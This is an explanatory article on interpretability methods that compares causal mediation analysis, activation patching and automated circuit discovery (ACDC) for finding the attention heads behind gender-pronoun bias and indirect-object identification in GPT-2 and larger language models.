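# How causal mediation analysis, automated circuit discovery and differentiable masking compare at locating the components behind a model's behaviour

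## Swapping activations to find what causes an output

A language model continues a text by giving every possible next word a probability. After "The nurse said that", OpenAI's GPT-2 models, released in 2019, give "she" a far higher probability than "he". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations behind such outputs. One of their basic tasks is localisation, which means finding the parts of a model that cause a given output.

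Three families of methods locate the components that cause an output in a transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2 and most language models since. All three replace part of the model's internal state during a run with the state from a different input, then measure how much the output changes. Causal mediation analysis tests components one at a time, automated circuit discovery removes connections between components, and differentiable masking learns by gradient descent which components matter. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) apply all three to GPT-2 small in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias in an English Language Model*.

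### How a transformer arrives at the next word

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, and the components in each layer add their outputs to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. A component "reads" from the stream by applying a matrix to it and "writes" by adding its result back in.

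Attention heads move information between positions. At the position of "that", a head computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, mixes the information at those positions according to the weights, and adds the mixture to the stream at "that". The other main component, the MLP, is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes attention as routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 10.9 is head 9 in layer 10.

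After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

In the nurse sentence, the model makes its prediction at the position of "that", a word with no gender. With this layout, only attention heads can move information about "nurse" there. Chintam and colleagues therefore concentrated on the 144 heads, although earlier work had stressed the role of MLPs in gender bias.

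### Nodes and edges

Since every write is an addition, the input to any component is the sum of the token vector and the outputs of all earlier components. For example, what a head in layer 2 adds is still part of the sum in layer 11. One can therefore treat the model as a set of nodes (the components) or as a graph, with an edge from each component to every later component that reads its output.

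Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that both pictures describe the same computation, but the two allow different experiments. Replacing a node's output changes the input of everything downstream, while replacing the value on one edge changes the input of only one receiver.

Swapping activations along single paths can show whether a component affects the output directly or only through another component, which swapping the whole node cannot. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component A that affects the output and a component B that reads from A. A may act only through B, or it may act directly while B merely boosts or dampens the signal.

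The drawback is the number of connections to test. An attention head has three separate inputs (query, key and value). For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, each input receives the outputs of 143 earlier heads and MLPs plus the token vector, so that head alone has 432 incoming edges. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the whole model at 32,000 edges.

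A circuit is a small subgraph that reproduces a chosen behaviour on its own. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identifies 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the market, and Tom handed a coin to", where the model predicts "Anna". This task, called indirect object identification, has become a standard test case for localisation methods.

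### Why reading information out of a component is not enough

An older way to look for gender information is with a probe, a separate classifier that predicts a property from a component's output. If the probe predicts the property accurately, the output contains that information, but the model may not use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, names this disconnect as a main limitation of the approach.

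*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, a Google model trained to fill in hidden words, uses the properties that a probe can detect in it. A linear probe on BERT's final representations could tell whether a word begins a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers then erased that property by repeatedly finding the directions a linear classifier could use and projecting them out, until no such classifier did better than guessing. BERT's word-prediction accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. When they erased coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on), accuracy fell from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by only about four points. Across the six properties they tried, probe accuracy did not predict how much erasing a property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

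In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense with 78% to 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Much of this came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with, but some remained when the researchers trained the vectors from scratch.

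So a probe might well find the gender associated with "nurse" in dozens of GPT-2's heads, including many that don't affect the pronoun. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats probing only as a way to suggest hypotheses, which further work, such as an intervention, has to confirm.

To intervene, a researcher changes the component and checks the output. Neural networks suit this method unusually well. A doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but a researcher can run the same sentence through the same model under any intervention, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.

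### Patching one head, step by step

The standard intervention is activation patching. Vig and colleagues pair "The nurse said that" with a counterfactual input, "The man said that", which differs in one word and reverses the model's preference. Testing head 10.9 takes three runs:

1. For the clean run, give the model "The nurse said that" and record the prediction. In Vig and colleagues' example "she" gets 22.4% and "he" 3.1%.
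2. For the counterfactual run, give it "The man said that" and save the output of head 10.9. Now "she" gets 2.4% and "he" 31.5%.
3. For the patched run, give it "The nurse said that" again, but when the computation reaches head 10.9, throw away the head's output and insert the saved one. Every later component computes as usual from the altered stream.

If the patched run gives the same pronoun probabilities as the clean run, swapping this head alone has no effect. If "he" becomes more likely relative to "she", the head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. In mediation analysis, this change is called the head's indirect effect. Repeating the patched run for each of the other 143 heads lets us rank all the heads by their indirect effects.

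The choice of counterfactual prompt determines which components rank highly. Both prompts here are in English, have the same grammar and call for a pronoun, so heads that handle only those features don't rank highly. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt finds components that deal with the language.

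### Which direction, and which replacement

The procedure above puts counterfactual values into a clean run to see which replacements disrupt the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and it tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. The reverse, which they call denoising, runs the model on "The man said that" and restores single heads to their "nurse" values to see which ones bring "she" back. This tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour.

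Noising and denoising can find different components. Suppose the model needs signals from two heads together to output "she". Corrupting either head breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising misses them because restoring one head has no effect while the other is still corrupted. If either head is enough, corrupting one changes nothing because the other still supplies the signal, so only denoising finds them.

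Real models contain such redundancy. In the indirect-object circuit, backup heads become active when researchers disable a main one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups compensate for about 70% of a lost contribution, which would leave about 30% of the head's effect visible. All three methods in Chintam and colleagues' comparison swap in the noising direction, so redundancy can cause any of them to miss a head. The risk is probably greatest when a method swaps heads one at a time.

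The researcher must also choose what to put in. The crudest replacement is a vector of zeros, but zero has no special meaning for a head's output and can push later layers into states that never occur in normal use. Mean ablation inserts the head's average output over a dataset, which keeps whatever is constant across the prompts and removes what varies. A counterfactual value is the head's actual output on another real sentence. This keeps the model closest to normal operation and lets the researcher choose which difference between the sentences to trace.

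In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much the choice of corruption matters by comparing word replacement with the cruder method of adding random noise to the token vectors. When they looked for the MLP layers behind factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak patching effect was two to five times higher with noise. On the indirect-object task, the two methods produced different sets of important heads, and noise made head 0.10 appear to hurt performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

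### Measuring the change

Four measures recur in this literature. The probability ratio divides the probability of "he" by that of "she", and the probability difference subtracts one from the other. The logit difference subtracts the logits instead, which comes to the same thing as taking the natural logarithm of the ratio. KL divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens, P in the clean run and Q in the patched run:

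$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they part.

The choice matters more than it seems to. In a hypothetical example that starts from Vig and colleagues' numbers, patching one head moves "he" to 5% and "she" to 20%. The last column shows what fraction of the distance from the clean run to the counterfactual run the patch covers.

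| Measure | Clean | Patched (invented) | Counterfactual | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio | 0.14 | 0.25 | 13.1 | 0.9% |
| Probability difference | −0.193 | −0.150 | 0.291 | 9% |
| Logit difference | −1.98 | −1.39 | 2.57 | 13% |
| KL divergence from clean run (all other words lumped together) | 0 | 0.006 | 0.52 | 1% |

The same patch looks negligible or substantial depending on the row. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because components add to the residual stream and the logits are a nearly linear function of it. Adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that damages the model indiscriminately lowers the wrong answer's logit too, which can look like an improvement. KL divergence captures any change in the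 output distribution, including the effect of losing a head that normally lowers the right answer's logit, but it also captures changes unrelated to pronouns.

Chintam and colleagues used the ratio for mediation analysis and the probability difference for circuit discovery. This difference in measures alone could explain some of the disagreement between the two methods' lists of heads.

### Faithfulness and overlap

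A ranking of heads does not settle whether the top few are enough to produce the behaviour. Faithfulness does. In the definition of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, a circuit is faithful if one can ablate every edge outside it without changing the model's behaviour on the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for localisation methods, turn this into a number:

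$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m is the output measure, N is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else swapped out, and ∅ is the model with everything swapped out. If m is the logit difference in favour of "she", the full model scores 1.98. Swapping every component for its "man" value reproduces the counterfactual run, which scores −2.57. If a circuit of ten heads scored 1.07, its faithfulness would be (1.07 + 2.57) / (1.98 + 2.57) = 3.64 / 4.55, or 0.80. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out heads that favour "he".

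Miller and colleagues found that small changes in how one ablates the model outside the circuit can shift these scores a great deal. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared keeping only a circuit's chosen edges with keeping every outgoing edge of the components those edges start from. Keeping every outgoing edge raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

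Researchers usually compare two lists of heads with the Jaccard index, the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union. Two lists of ten that share seven heads contain 13 distinct heads, so their index is 7/13, or 0.54. Two random lists of ten from GPT-2 small's 144 heads would share 0.7 heads on average, an index of roughly 0.04. Overlap is no substitute for faithfulness, as Hanna and colleagues warn, because two lists can share most of their heads and still differ in the one that matters.

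The three methods can be compared on how much computation they need, whether they select the same heads as each other, and whether they would select those heads again on prompts very different from "The nurse said that". In GPT-2 small, swapping heads one at a time takes 144 patched runs per sentence, while testing every edge takes about 32,000.

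## Causal mediation analysis of gender bias in GPT-2

Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics, where researchers use it to separate the ways a treatment affects an outcome. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug can therefore affect the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

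One can isolate the direct route by giving the drug while holding each patient's aspirin intake at its level without the drug. The indirect route is harder to isolate because there is nothing to hold fixed that would stop the drug from acting directly. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with the drug, so that any change must come from the aspirin.

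Write x for the drug, x* for no drug, Z for the aspirin, Y for the outcome and E for the average over patients. The total effect (TE), natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are then:

$$TE = E[Y_{x}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

$$NDE = E[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

$$NIE = E[Y_{x^*,\,Z_{x}}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in other systems they may not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug alone does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the natural indirect effect is also zero, and the treatment's whole effect comes from the interaction between the two. Two attention heads in a transformer can depend on each other in the same way.

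### The three effects in a language model

Vig and colleagues treat the prompt as the treatment, a component of the model as the mediator and the model's pronoun preference as the outcome. They measure the preference with the probability ratio, where u is the prompt:

$$y(u)=\frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical pronoun}\mid u)}{p(\text{stereotypical pronoun}\mid u)}$$

The intervention, which they call set-gender, replaces the profession with a word of the opposite gender, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". In the nurse example this raises the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to 13.1, and the total effect is the proportional change:

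$$TE=\frac{13.1}{0.14}-1\approx 92.6$$

They divide by the starting ratio because it varies so much from prompt to prompt. The other two effects follow the same pattern, where "null" means the unchanged prompt and z is the component's value:

$$NDE=E_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{set-gender},\,z_{\text{null}}}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)}-1\right]\qquad NIE=E_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{null},\,z_{\text{set-gender}}}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)}-1\right]$$

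For the direct effect, the input is "The man said that" and the component keeps its value from "The nurse said that". For the indirect effect, the input is "The nurse said that" and the component takes its value from "The man said that", as in the previous section's patched run. The hypothetical patch there would have an indirect effect of 0.25/0.14 − 1, or about 0.8.

### Prompts and interventions

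Vig and colleagues ran the analysis on five sizes of GPT-2, from a distilled version with 82 million parameters to GPT-2 XL with 1.6 billion. They used different prompts for neurons and for attention heads.

The neuron experiments used the Professions dataset, which combines 17 templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts, such as "The nurse said that" and "The nurse cried because". A neuron here is one of the numbers in a word's vector at a given layer. The researchers swapped neurons only at the position of the profession word.

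The attention-head experiments use prompts adapted from WinoBias and Winogender, two sets of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. One WinoBias prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" suggests the farmer. The outcome is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring", and the intervention changes "she" to "he".

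In these experiments, Vig and colleagues replaced only the weights a head uses to mix information from different positions, not the head's output. They recorded how strongly each head attended from "he" to the other words, then imposed those weights in the run on "she". This changes which positions the head draws on but not the information at those positions.

Swapping only the attention weights leaves out much less on WinoBias than it would on the Professions prompts. The two WinoBias prompts are identical up to the pronoun, and GPT-2 computes each position only from itself and earlier ones, so the information at every earlier word is the same in both runs. The swap therefore leaves out only what a head copies from the pronoun itself. On the Professions prompts, a head that gave "nurse" and "man" the same attention weight would show no effect, even if it carried the word's gender to the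 end of the prompt.

Vig and colleagues also filtered the prompts behind their main WinoBias results, dropping every prompt with a negative total effect and then the quarter of the rest with the smallest effects. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of the 160 development prompts and raised the average total effect from 0.12 to 0.25. The counts imply that on about a quarter of the original prompts, changing the pronoun moved the model against the stereotype.

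| Model | Heads | Total effect, WinoBias | Total effect, Professions | Sum of single-neuron effects, Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distil | 72 | 0.12 | 130.9 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.25 | 112.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 0.77 | 116.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 0.75 | 96.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 1.05 | 225.2 | 2.9 |

GPT-2 small with random weights had a total effect of only 0.07 on WinoBias and 0.12 on Professions, so nearly all of the bias comes from training. The Professions average for the trained GPT-2 small combines very different total effects, 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones.

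### Which heads and neurons carry the effect

When Vig and colleagues changed the attention weights of one head at a time in GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, a shorter version of the study, lists the strongest as heads 5.8, 5.10 and 4.6. In the nurse and farmer sentence, head 5.10 attends to the stereotypical candidate for the pronoun, 5.8 to the words just after that candidate, and 4.6 to the other candidate.

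The neurons with the strongest effects, by contrast, were in the embedding (the token vector before any layer acts on it) and the first layer. Swapping about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of swapping all of them, and 57% of that group came from the embedding and first layer.

This result follows partly from the experiment's design. Replacing all 768 numbers in the embedding of "nurse" with those for "man" gives the model the same input as if the word were "man", so the embedding alone can produce the full total effect. By the later layers, attention heads have copied some of the information to other positions, which the swap does not change. But the design does not fully determine the pattern, since the effect spread across all layers when the researchers replaced professions with "person" and measured the probability of "they".

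Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, reused the method to study how debiasing changes GPT-2 small and BERT. They debiased the models by training them further, either on text with the genders swapped or with a higher rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The largest changes were again in the neurons of the first two layers, including the embedding.

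Later studies give less support to the finding that the heads are concentrated in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues used different prompts and found the heads with the strongest effects in later layers. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) masked heads in Llama-7B one at a time and found that the 20 with the largest effect on gender bias were spread across all layers. The finding that few heads matter can also depend on the measure. There is no single obvious way to score a two-word continuation with BERT, and Vig and colleagues found that the effect in BERT-large was concentrated in a few heads under one scoring scheme but not under another.

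### Choosing a set of heads

Vig and colleagues wanted to find how many heads it takes to reproduce the whole effect. They used two shortcuts because 144 heads have about 10¹⁵ subsets of size ten alone, too many to test them all.

Top-k measures each head once, on its own, and takes the k heads with the largest effects. Greedy selection starts with the strongest head. It then measures each remaining head again with the chosen heads already swapped, adds the one that raises the joint effect most, and repeats. Choosing ten heads this way takes 1,395 measurements, compared with 144 for top-k.

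Top-k selection assumes that heads act independently, so that the effect of a set is the sum of its members' effects. If heads A, B and C have individual effects of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.05, but A and B shift attention to the same word, swapping both might give an effect of only 0.10. Top-k would still pick A and B, whereas greedy selection would pick A and C, which together give 0.15.

Greedy selection misses pairs of heads that matter only in combination, because adding either head alone does not raise the effect. A theorem guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best possible score, but only if additions never lower the score and each adds less as the set grows. Vig and colleagues note that indirect effects break both conditions, so the guarantee does not apply.

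On WinoBias, changing ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them at once. The first six heads that greedy selection chose were all in layers 4 and 5. On Winogender, about 4% of the heads were enough. Many of the other 134 heads on WinoBias lower the indirect effect, which offsets others that raise it.

### Do the effects add up?

Vig and colleagues tested the independence assumption by comparing the sum of the single-head effects on WinoBias with the effect of changing all heads together. The two differed by only 0.7% to 11.3% across the GPT-2 sizes, so they concluded that the heads work mostly independently. For each of the top heads in GPT-2 small, the direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear.

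The neurons behaved very differently. In GPT-2 small the single-neuron effects summed to 4.0, while swapping all neurons at once gave 112.3. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, meaning that the neurons amplify each other. This is a problem for the neuron ranking. Greedy selection needed too much computation for so many neurons, so they used top-k in blocks of 96. That method assumes the neurons act independently, which their own figures support least for neurons.

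Part of the gap between the summed and joint effects comes from the measure. Adding a fixed amount to the logit difference multiplies the probability ratio, so the effects of neurons that act independently on the logits still compound when the neurons are swapped together. Many small effects that sum to 4.0 would compound to about e⁴ − 1, or 54, which is half of the joint effect. In GPT-2 XL, the same calculation gives 17 from a sum of 2.9, against a joint effect of 225. These figures treat every prompt as average, and a few prompts with very large ratios could widen the gap without any real interaction, so it is hard to tell from the published sums how much synergy remains.

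The same reasoning makes the result for heads less surprising. With a total effect of only 0.25, compounding barely matters, and a nonlinear model can look almost linear over such a small change.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, make this precise. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the counterfactual one and M the component. They define the interaction as:

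$$INT=\big[Y(a)-Y(a,M(a'))\big]-\big[Y(a',M(a))-Y(a')\big]$$

The first bracket is the component's effect measured by noising, and the second is its effect measured by denoising. If the two are equal, the interaction is zero and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

Vig and colleagues checked this condition across all heads and WinoBias prompts. A line fitted to the two sides had a slope of 1.04, close to the ideal of 1, but explained only 78% of the variance, so the condition holds better on average than for individual heads and prompts.

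Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves the information flowing around the component, and how sharply the later layers curve. Changing "she" to "he" is a tiny edit, so the first two quantities are small. The researchers therefore attribute the additivity on WinoBias to the prompts.

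Noising and denoising can rank a model's attention heads differently, depending on the task. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two rankings of all heads was 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task whose prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. It was 0.60 on a gender-bias task from Vig and colleagues, and 0.51 on the indirect-object task with unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation on the indirect-object task was 0.15.

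### Heads that back each other up

The interaction that does most damage to one-at-a-time scores is redundancy, and the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit are the standard example.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how badly these backups mislead a search. Three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small write the correct name to the output. Removing all three lowered the logit difference between the correct and the wrong name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their combined contribution. The researchers then tested how well different scores distinguish those eight from the other heads. Scoring each head by the effect of removing it alone ranked a backup above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

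Their own method measures each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grew. This raised the figure to 94%. They also prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as a head that plays no part in the task. When it does, no refinement of a score that tests heads one at a time can distinguish the two.

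For this to work, someone must already know the main heads. When Gong and colleagues tested other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%. Greedy selection partly solves this problem because it measures the remaining heads again after each addition. The closest equivalent in their comparison, which scores heads only after the name movers have been removed, reached 76%.

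Changing the direction of the swap changes which heads rank too low. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that name mover 9.9 ranks first among all 144 heads by denoising but twelfth by noising. Four of the backup heads rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. However, all nine heads that help detect the repeated name rank in the top 26 by noising, and only one of them does by denoising.

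It is less clear how often a backup really takes over. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were in place. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent self-repair is opposition between heads that already exists in the intact model. The choice of replacement may explain some of the disagreement, since Gong and colleagues set heads to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted the heads' values from a counterfactual prompt.

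Backups are probably only a modest problem for the WinoBias heads. If the backups were strong, the heads' joint effect would be much larger than the sum of their single effects. The two are nearly equal, although interactions of opposite sign could cancel out. The comparison also covers only attention weights on a filtered set of near-identical prompts, so it doesn't show whether backups matter for head outputs on the Professions prompts.

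### Head-level mediation in larger models

Researchers still use the method in much the same form. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads in six models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. Their prompts introduce a technician as "he" and a customer as "she", then mention the technician again, and the model has to supply the right pronoun. They patched each head's output at the last token from one version of a prompt into another with the sentences in a different order, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the log-probability of the right pronoun.

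Unlike Vig and colleagues, they then removed the top-ranked heads cumulatively, testing on 50 prompts they had not used for the ranking. Zeroing the top 11 heads cut OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.16, while zeroing 11 random heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing the top 29 heads cut accuracy from 0.88 to 0.30.

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell only from 1.00 to 0.96, the same drop as with random heads. Trinley and colleagues suggest that Llama spreads the computation over more heads. Backup heads would produce the same result, and ranking single heads cannot distinguish the two explanations.

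Written reasoning can also compensate for the loss of heads that mediation analysis finds. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) applied the method to abstract visual reasoning in a larger model, Gemma-4-26B, and found that a few heads carried nearly all of the effect. Zeroing the three strongest heads reduced the accuracy of the model's direct answers to chance. With those heads still zeroed, accuracy returned to 100% when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

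## Automated circuit discovery in GPT-2 small

A ranking of heads by indirect effect does not show how the heads connect, whereas a circuit does.

### Tracing a circuit by hand

Researchers found the first circuits in GPT-2 small by working backwards from the output. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model usually completes with a number above 32. They scored it by the total probability of end years after the start year, YY, minus the total probability of the others:

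$$\sum_{y>YY}p_y-\sum_{y\le YY}p_y$$

GPT-2 small scores 81.7% on average. In the counterfactual prompts the start year ends in 01, so a component that normally favours years after 32 instead favours years after 01, which include wrong answers such as 15.

The researchers first replaced each component's direct contribution to the output without changing its effect on other components. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest effects. But an MLP at the end of the prompt has no direct access to the start year, "32", at an earlier position, so other components had to supply it. The researchers then tested which components act through MLP 11, then through MLPs 10, 9 and 8. They found a group of heads in layers 5 to 9 that attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the prompt, where the MLPs raise the probability of later years. These heads get the year from MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads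 in layer 0.

Hanna and colleagues tested the main part of the circuit, from the middle-layer heads onwards, by giving the model the real prompt along the circuit's connections and the counterfactual prompt everywhere else. The model still scored 72.7%. When they swapped the two prompts, the score fell to −36.6%.

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit the same way. They started with the name mover heads, then looked for the heads that steer the name movers' attention, and then for the heads that feed into those.

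Conmy and colleagues noticed that circuit-discovery projects share a workflow. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset that elicits it and a metric to measure it. They decide which units to divide the model into, then patch those units repeatedly until they have isolated a subgraph. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the patching. Researchers still have to make the first two choices and work out what the components in the subgraph do.

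### The ACDC algorithm

ACDC starts with the full graph and tries to delete each edge once:

1. Sort the components so that the output comes first and every component comes before the ones it reads from.
2. Take the next component in that order and pick one of its incoming edges.
3. Replace the value on that edge with the value the sender has on the counterfactual prompt. All edges deleted earlier keep their counterfactual values too.
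4. Run the model and measure how far its predictions now lie from those of the intact model.
5. If the divergence has risen by less than the threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
6. Repeat for the component's other incoming edges, then move on to the next component.

Write G for the full model, H for the graph that remains so far and H_new for the same graph without the edge under test. ACDC deletes the edge if:

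$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{new})-D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$$

The divergence is an average over all the prompts in the dataset.

Suppose a tiny model has an early head A and a late head B. Both read the input and both write to the output, and B also reads A. The prompt is "The nurse said that", the counterfactual is "The man said that", and τ is 0.05. With invented numbers, a run might go like this:

| Edge tested | Divergence before | Divergence with edge cut | Rise | Decision |
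|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | keep |
| A → output | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | delete |
| A → B | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.29 | keep |
| input → B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | delete |
| input → A | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.47 | keep |

The result is a chain from the input through A and B to the output. Patching whole heads would have shown that both A and B matter, but not that A affects the output almost entirely through B.

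The threshold τ limits the rise from each deletion but not the total rise. Here, two deletions that each passed the test left the circuit 0.05 away from the model. In a graph with 32,000 edges, thousands of small rises can add up to a large one, so a low τ does not guarantee a faithful circuit.

ACDC works backwards from the output, which lets it discard irrelevant components completely. Once it has deleted every edge that leaves a component, the edges that enter that component can't affect the output, so ACDC deletes them too.

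Unlike one-at-a-time patching, ACDC tests each edge in a partly pruned model. If two edges are redundant with each other, ACDC deletes the first one it tests. The second then becomes necessary, and ACDC keeps it.

### Greater-Than

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on 100 of the year prompts. It kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 belong to the circuit found by hand. It also recovered all five types of component they distinguished in that circuit: head 0.1, heads 0.3 and 0.5, the early MLPs, the middle-layer heads and the late MLPs.

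ACDC recovered the outline of the circuit well, but its details less well. The hand-found circuit has 262 edges in the version used for comparison, and ACDC found about a quarter of them.

The figure of 262 depends partly on a judgement. Hanna and colleagues had not worked out which early components determine where the middle-layer heads attend, and let all the early components contribute. Counting every such connection would have more than doubled the circuit's size, so Conmy and colleagues included only those from the early MLPs.

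The run also departed from the standard algorithm by using the probability difference between valid and invalid years instead of KL divergence. The threshold τ was 0.01585.

### Indirect object identification at two thresholds

For the indirect-object task, Conmy and colleagues used 50 sentences built from a single template. The counterfactual sentences contained three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and there was no right answer.

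With KL divergence and τ at 0.0575, ACDC kept nine attention heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. They include name movers and some of the heads that stop the name movers from attending to the repeated name. Conmy and colleagues judge these nine enough to complete the task. ACDC missed the other 17, including the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the correct name's score.

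Conmy's *Automatic Circuit Discovery* describes an earlier version of the tool, which gave a similar outline. With a threshold of a 7% change in logit difference, it found the name movers, head 8.6 and the connection from head 4.11 to head 5.5, which helps detect the repeated name.

At a much lower threshold of 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges. The circuit now included the two negative name movers, but also many heads not in the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

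We can't easily tell whether those extra heads are mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the two. The results were close for most sets of heads, but when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal left the two 3.09 apart in logit difference, or 87% of the full model's score. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that the 26 heads do not cover, and some of ACDC's extra heads could be involved in these.

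The comparison is even less certain for edges. Conmy and colleagues turned the published circuit into a list of edges by linking every head in each group to every head in the groups connected to it. This gave 1,041 edges, many of which nobody had tested individually.

### A circuit for gendered pronouns

*Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small*, a January 2023 hackathon project by Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer, applied ACDC to a task closer to the nurse prompts. Given "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", GPT-2 small predicts "he". The counterfactual prompts start with "That person" in place of the name, which removes the clue to gender.

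Mathwin and Corlouer split the graph by position as well as by component, so that the same head counts separately at "Dave", at "is" and at the end of the prompt. Conmy and colleagues, who report a run on 100 of these prompts with τ at 0.05, describe a path with three stages:

1. At the name, head 0.4 and MLP 0 process the word "Dave", and later MLPs, especially 3 and 5, develop the result.
2. At "is", heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend back to the name and bring in information about it. MLP 7 then processes this information. It has more incoming edges at this position than any other component in the circuit.
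3. At the end of the prompt, heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend to "is" and write the expected pronoun to the output. MLPs 10 and 11 have the largest direct effects on the prediction.

Information about the name's gender therefore reaches the end of the prompt through "is", which is not a gendered word. A ranking of heads could have included all five without showing this intermediate step.

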